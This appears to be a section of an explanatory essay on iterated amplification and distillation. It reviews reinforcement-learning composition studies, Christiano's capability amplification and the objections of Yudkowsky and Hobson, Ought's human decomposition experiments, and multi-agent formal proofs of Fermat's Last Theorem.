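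Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three operations, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single operations had almost no effect on these longer problems. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the two-operation problems did not help either, and its accuracy on three-operation problems never exceeded 2.6%.

The trained model's lead grew with more attempts. On problems with five operations, it was 4 percentage points ahead with one attempt and about 25 points ahead with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new abilities because they used tasks the original models could already solve with enough attempts, so training did little to encourage new ones.

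The model's accuracy still falls quickly with length, from 64% for two operations to about 30% for three and 15% for four. If it kept halving with each added operation, it would be about 0.2% for ten. But a 15% success rate is high enough to learn from, because 16 attempts (the number Yuan and colleagues used in training) would include at least one success 93% of the time. A second round could therefore train on four-operation problems, and later rounds on longer ones. Reaching ten operations this way would take far fewer attempts than training on ten-operation problems from the start.

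*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already seen some solved two-part examples. Without them, it produced no improvement, even though the model could do the individual parts. The two results may differ because Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, which their model could sometimes complete by chance.

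*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) explains the disagreement by separating whether the original model can carry out each step from whether it ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts. If it can do both, reinforcement learning makes the solutions more common. If it can carry out the steps but never completes a solution, it gets no reward and may learn nothing. If it can't carry out some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests on three small language models, some models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve. A modest number of examples showing the steps combined was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

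The model's own answers can supply those examples. In a test with Python programs, Shin and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter model write three functions separately, and a fixed rule joined them into one program. This amplification step provided the first successes. After brief training on the joined programs, the model reached 55.6% accuracy through reinforcement learning with a checker. Reinforcement learning alone needed twice the computing budget (measured in text generated and used for training) to reach 54.3%.

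In mathematics, the results depend on how training presents the combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models could learn two skills separately, often with over 69% accuracy on each, and still fail when a problem required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of existing problems, in which the answer to the first becomes part of the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Such pairs are easy to make because the answers to the original problems are already known.

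Combining known skills seems easier than finding a new kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they solved 60–70% of problems with unfamiliar combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. They still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different approach, such as finding a perfectly repeating path.

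### Learning to take larger steps

A model that learns to chain ten steps correctly still has to carry out all ten. For an exponential speedup, training must also shorten the work. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, looked for such shortening in a task where a small transformer simplifies a string of symbols by applying rewriting rules. They knew everything in the transformer's original training data and could check every step it wrote.

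When rewarded only for correct final answers, the model first became more reliable at the basic rules. It then learned to replace several rules in a row with one larger step, and to carry out independent steps at the same time. It reused the larger steps that worked and solved problems that the original model rarely solved even when given many more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful solutions worked well early on but then stalled, partly because the model picked up many invalid shortcuts.

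The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained the language model Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid shortened solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. This is much closer to the ambitious view of amplification than a rise in pass@1 would be, because the model had learned to do in one step what used to take several. But if each larger step replaces at most five smaller ones, a solution becomes at most five times shorter. For an exponential saving, the model would have to keep combining these larger steps into still larger ones.

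### When the gains would compound

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if companies repeated this kind of compression many times. Companies can use extra inference, the computing a model does when it answers, either to answer customers' questions, which makes every answer more expensive, or to produce better training data for the next model.

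Ord's version of the loop starts with a model like GPT-4o. Developers amplify it by letting it reason at length, as OpenAI's o1 does, and then train a new model to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. They then amplify the new model, and repeat the process for as long as each round helps. AlphaGo Zero shows that such a loop can run for many rounds, about 1,160 in its case, judging by figures from Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay.

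Under a rough rule in the essay, each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining, so letting a model do 100 times as much reasoning would be worth about 25 times as much pretraining. If distillation preserved this gain in full and every round repeated it, ten rounds would be worth 10^14 times as much pretraining.

That would be an extraordinary result, and Ord says it is not at all clear that the loop would work. It could run into several obstacles:

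- **Longer reasoning may stop helping.** Many current ways of using extra inference reach a plateau, after which more computing makes no difference.
- **Each new model may have to be larger.** If every round required 50% more parameters, the model would be about 3,300 times larger after twenty rounds, and each call would cost about 3,300 times as much. In the earlier formula for the cost of training, s would grow exponentially with the number of rounds.
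- **The rounds may be too slow or too numerous.** A thousand rounds are practical for a Go program, but not if each one takes weeks.
- **The loop may work only in some subjects.** Ord mentions mathematics and programming, where a checker can pick out the good answers.

For other subjects, Ord suggests generating many essays, editing them several times and keeping only the best. This still requires a judge, and if the model judges its own essays, its errors can carry over into the next model, as they did in the small transformers that trained on their own wrong sums.

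Language models learn some kinds of reasoning much better than others, so the gains from repeated self-training may also build on each other for one task and stall for another.

### Language models without an answer key

Huang and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that a language model can improve without an external checker. The model trains on the answers that most of its own attempts agree on, which is a simple form of amplification by voting.

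Shin and colleagues have come closer to the full method with language models, using the same procedure as in their small transformers. In one task, a 2-billion-parameter model had to turn a written description into a chain of text-processing commands. It first learned 119 commands one at a time. Three rounds followed, with chains of two, three and four commands. In each round, the model wrote a command for every step in a description, a fixed rule joined the commands, and the model trained to produce the whole chain at once. Nobody told the model whether a chain was right, and a filter removed only those that weren't valid code.

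After three rounds, the model averaged 88% accuracy on chains of two to six commands, including lengths it had never trained on. Training on its own direct answers helped little. But the gains depended on practice with the particular commands. Average accuracy fell to 73% when a chain included one command that the model had learned only in isolation, and to 46% when it had learned all the commands that way.

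The other task used questions with several parts, such as what year the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The model answered "King George III" to the first part and "1820" to the second, then trained to answer the full question directly. Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters all improved. In the first round, only 45% of the smallest model's training answers and 65% of the largest model's were correct, and the smallest model improved least. Accuracy on four-part questions rose even in the first two rounds, which used only two- and three-part questions.

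These experiments include repeated amplification and distillation with no answer key for the harder questions, but the trees are tiny. The model doesn't have to search through the about 2.8 trillion ways to choose six commands from 119, because the description lists the steps in order. No company appears to have published results from training a leading language model by having it split hard problems over many rounds without an external checker.

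The command descriptions in one task came already divided into steps, and the people who prepared the question set for the other had already written the subquestions. Shin and colleagues leave open how a model could find such decompositions itself and tell whether they are valid.

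## Whether hard problems break into pieces that limited reasoners can solve

For a problem that nobody has broken down yet, H and X have to find a way to split it, and keep splitting the pieces until they are easy enough to answer. If they can't, HCH gives a bad answer. A model that imitates HCH perfectly in one call is faster but gives the same bad answer.

### Where a chain of policies stops

*Capability amplification* offers a way to describe how far the method can get. A policy is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a trained model. The amplification of a policy A, written A⁺, is whatever a person can do with A's help within a time limit, such as a day. One policy is at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in every situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C is then reachable from A if either of these holds:

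- A⁺ is at least as good as C.
- Some policy B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

All the policies except A⁺ must come from a class that developers can run efficiently, such as ten-layer networks. Christiano's ideal is to reach every policy in the class, starting from one that does nothing.

An obstruction is a division of the class of policies into a lower and an upper group, where amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one that matches any policy in the upper group. If some policies are unreachable, an obstruction must lie below them. In the multiplication example, amplifying a policy that gets small products right produces a match for one that gets larger products right, and this repeats until the products are too large for the network.

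In Christiano's example of a chain that stops, a person's brain encodes a random function, f. The person hears a string of 0s and 1s, one per second, and then answers 0 or 1. The only way to find the value of f for a string is to ask the person. With a time limit of ten seconds, a policy can give the correct answer for all 2,046 strings of one to ten bits, but the person never has time to hear an 11-bit string. Each value of f is independent of the others, so the answers for shorter strings don't help, and neither does adding more copies or more rounds.

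This matters only if f contains something useful, because if f is just noise, any other noise would do as well. Christiano wrote that in the worst case, f encodes information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An AI that knows f could then outcompete one that can't learn it.

One reader, Chris Leong, pointed out that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one, so the only route to a good policy may go through a worse one. Another reader added that there are exponentially many policies no better than A⁺ and no clear way to tell which of them to amplify next. A policy can therefore be reachable even if nobody could find the chain that leads to it.

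### A textbook that none of its authors understands

In the case that Christiano found hard, a group of people must write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each has one day, and none has ever encountered calculus. A day may be too short for any of them to learn the theory, whatever they read. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. If no way of organising these people can produce the textbook, no amplification procedure built from them can either.

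In a later discussion, a commenter raised a similar objection about scientists who each have a week to work. If it takes a week to digest what earlier scientists found, each one runs out of time before adding anything. Christiano replied that people could divide up the knowledge as well as the work. One person could reason about "the theory that satisfies conditions A and B", while one colleague knows what A is and another knows what B is.

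Christiano thought amplification would work for anything that people can formalise, including calculus. Intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach a conclusion that would take longer to derive from the formal rules, and amplification is good at replacing fast intuition with many slow steps. It is less clear how amplification would handle skills that nobody can write down, like the rules of thumb in Dai's account of creative insight. A tree of people who each see a small part of the problem would have to relearn such a skill from scratch.

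Donald Hobson doubted that a tree of people with average mathematical ability could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone replied that the method doesn't require average people. Developers can pick an excellent human and train that person for the role, and some people might be able to do almost anything in such a tree even if others couldn't.

Hobson then imagined copies of Euclid, the ancient Greek geometer, with a few hours each. He would still be surprised if they proved the theorem, because modern mathematics builds concepts on other concepts, and in some areas just reading the definitions would take all their time. He also doubted that a threshold lay between an average person and an unusually clever one, since the gap between them is small in absolute terms.

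Training could solve part of Euclid's problem, since a person who knows modern number theory doesn't need to read the definitions. But training can't teach concepts that nobody has invented yet. Hobson expected today's mathematicians to have the same difficulty with undiscovered branches of mathematics.

### Trying every proof

Copies of Euclid could find a proof without understanding it. Each copy would take a partly written formal proof, make a new version for every possible next symbol, and pass each version to another copy. The last copies would check whether their versions follow the rules of logic. If a proof of the permitted length exists, one of them would find it.

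However, a proof of only 1,000 characters, written with 50 different symbols, is one of about 10^1,699 possible strings. The tree is only 1,000 levels deep, so the number of training rounds is feasible, but X would have to learn which partial proofs can be completed. For standard proof systems, this is as hard as any problem in NP, so a fast X that was right about every theorem would make all of those problems easy. X might still learn to find proofs of the theorems people care about, but it would need good mathematical judgement, which the brute-force strategy was meant to make unnecessary.

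Hobson also thought such a search would be unsafe, because among so many strings, some copy would come across one that isn't a proof but persuades its readers to pass it up the tree.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* generalises the brute-force idea. Ought is a non-profit that studied how to divide thinking among people who each have little time, in this case 15 minutes. A person can't read a list of a million items in 15 minutes, but can use a pointer, a label that stands for the list, and ask others about parts of it. If people can split tasks and pass pointers, together they can run any computer program, as in Hubinger's result for strong HCH, with each person carrying out one step. They can do this without knowing what the program does, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought such a group could solve a hard problem only in this way.

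### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised the approach in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He asked how people who start out knowing only arithmetic, and who can learn algebra by the end of their single day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives (how quickly slopes change) without writing out the full table of them, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Acceleration is a familiar example of a second derivative, but Yudkowsky knew of no simple metaphor that would explain the whole method to someone without calculus.

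He called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. The arrangement is a problem for safety as well as ability. Christiano wanted to build the system from people, or imitations of people, because they have good intentions, but they can't use those intentions to guide the system if none of them knows what it is doing.

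Yudkowsky also compared amplification to a network whose Go moves get better when it runs for longer. A second network could learn to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, and the process could continue from there. But if the original network stops improving at some point, the training only reaches the same limit sooner. In the same way, amplification can go only as far as the people in it would get with unlimited time. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each had one day to work would ever invent fire or the wheel.

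Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as necessary. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected even people who each have only a short time to eventually reach good enough answers.

Christiano's position is easier to defend because amplification doesn't have to be efficient. In *Capability amplification*, A takes one second, while the amplified version may take a day, 86,400 times as long. In the later discussion, Christiano explained that an inefficient procedure mainly increases the number of rounds, since training never runs the whole tree. Small gains per round are enough, since a measure of ability that improved by 1% each round would double in 70 rounds.

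Some kinds of inefficiency still matter. Each amplification step must use little enough compute to run many times, which rules out trying every proof. If there is an obstruction, the gain from each round eventually falls to zero, so more rounds don't help. The complete method also has to stay competitive, and Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would be "almost totally doomed".

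Christiano described his dispute with Yudkowsky as one about "the decomposability of cognitive work". He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks they disagreed about and testing them. He thought it was possible to do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

### Experiments with people

Ought ran some of the most direct tests. In autumn 2018, it had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program to solve. Each person had ten minutes, then handed over the code and a shared page of notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

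The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 problems and solving four. That is 12 hours per solved problem, although the figure includes many problems that had only a few turns. The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read what others had tried. They made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

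The relay was less efficient than working alone, but the players were inexperienced and had little chance to develop better methods. Hobson described the same reading problem for Euclid, and here it appeared in puzzles that one person can finish in an evening.

Ought also tried having people split tasks into subtasks. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any task of interesting complexity required "extremely large trees of work". Ought therefore switched in March 2019 from producing answers to judging them, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

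In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could lie about what the text said. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and another judge decided between their answers in the same way. The trees of questions again grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without answering the original question. Ought later had the experts agree on a single branch to explore, and reported that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

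Ought (2020) used smaller trees with a fixed shape. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made true and false claims about them. They supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and other experts chose quotations to rebut them. Participants judged one step each without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The system accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

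| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Accuracy rose with tree depth, but Ought chose the rule for combining judgements separately for each depth, after seeing the data. Other rules gave accuracies as low as 55%, and the results don't establish that the deepest trees were better than trees with only quotations. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

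Some mistakes happened because the necessary context didn't fit into a short quotation. In one case, the expert supported the false claim that a film featured high-school activists by quoting phrases in which the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. A larger tree might have helped, but judges would have had to get more steps right. If judges have an independent 90% chance of approving each valid step, they approve every step of a true four-step claim about 66% of the time, and every step of a true 30-step claim only about 4% of the time.

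Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and turned to building Elicit, a tool for forecasting. The experiments are only weak evidence against amplification, because in the full method X would answer most subquestions in one call, so nobody would have to wait months for a tree to finish. But they give little reason to hope that people will find good decompositions easily. Ought had expected players to discover good strategies through practice, but found that they mostly learned tricks specific to the game.

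### Models that split their own tasks

In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2 to split questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?", look up the parts with Google and combine the results. The system answered about 30% of these questions correctly. For estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model's steps matched a person's only 15% of the time. Models have since become much better at breaking questions down.

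In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model decide how to split a very long text. The text sits in a programming environment, much like data behind one of Ought's pointers, and the model writes code to examine parts of it and send them to further model calls. This worked on inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model could read at once. On a task that requires finding all pairs of entries that meet some condition, GPT-5 scored below 0.1% alone and 58% with this system. A typical run cost about as much as a direct call or less, but some cost far more.

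The saving comes from the structure of the task. A list of 1,000 entries has about 500,000 pairs, but a model can classify each entry once and leave the pairing to ordinary code. The trees were also shallow, because the extra calls couldn't make calls of their own. The results show that splitting can get around a limit on how much a model reads, which was also the judges' main handicap in Ought's experiments. They leave open whether splitting can also help when a model can't understand the material.

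### Teams of agents and known proofs

The largest recent examples come from formal mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. AI agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 440 lines per theorem.

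*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how dozens of agents and one researcher divided the work. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done, like Ought's relay players. A shared graph solved this by linking every statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement, and the graph showed which pieces were ready to prove. An agent could use a theorem that another had proved without reading its proof, because Lean had already checked it. The graph also kept agents from repeating work on overlapping subquestions, since a theorem needs only one proof however many others depend on it.

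In November, a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without the original platform or a researcher directing the work. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They wrote about a third of the original team's roughly 6 billion tokens (fragments of words), and their proof was a seventh as long. But they started with more help. Martin reports that they received 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself, and 47 lemmas from the earlier work with their proofs. The top level of the decomposition was therefore already in place.

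Both runs show that agents can divide an enormous task into pieces and reliably combine the results, which supports Christiano's claim that people can distribute formal knowledge. They also suggest why the film-review experiments went so much worse. Every Lean theorem specifies exactly what it assumes and proves, and a program checks each step, so the agents never have to guess what another agent meant or vote on whether an argument is sound.

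But both teams formalised a proof that mathematicians had already found. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic's version follows the early literature and "adds nothing" mathematically. He was still excited because it shows how much existing mathematics AI can now formalise. The important difference for amplification is that Andrew Wiles and others had already found the main ideas and worked out the order of the proof.

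The agents weren't limited reasoners in Hobson's sense either. Each ran a model that had already learned a lot of modern mathematics, so the team resembled a thousand trained mathematicians more than a thousand copies of Euclid. A closer test of Hobson's doubt would be to train a model only on texts written before calculus, then see whether many copies, each working for a short time, could develop calculus together.
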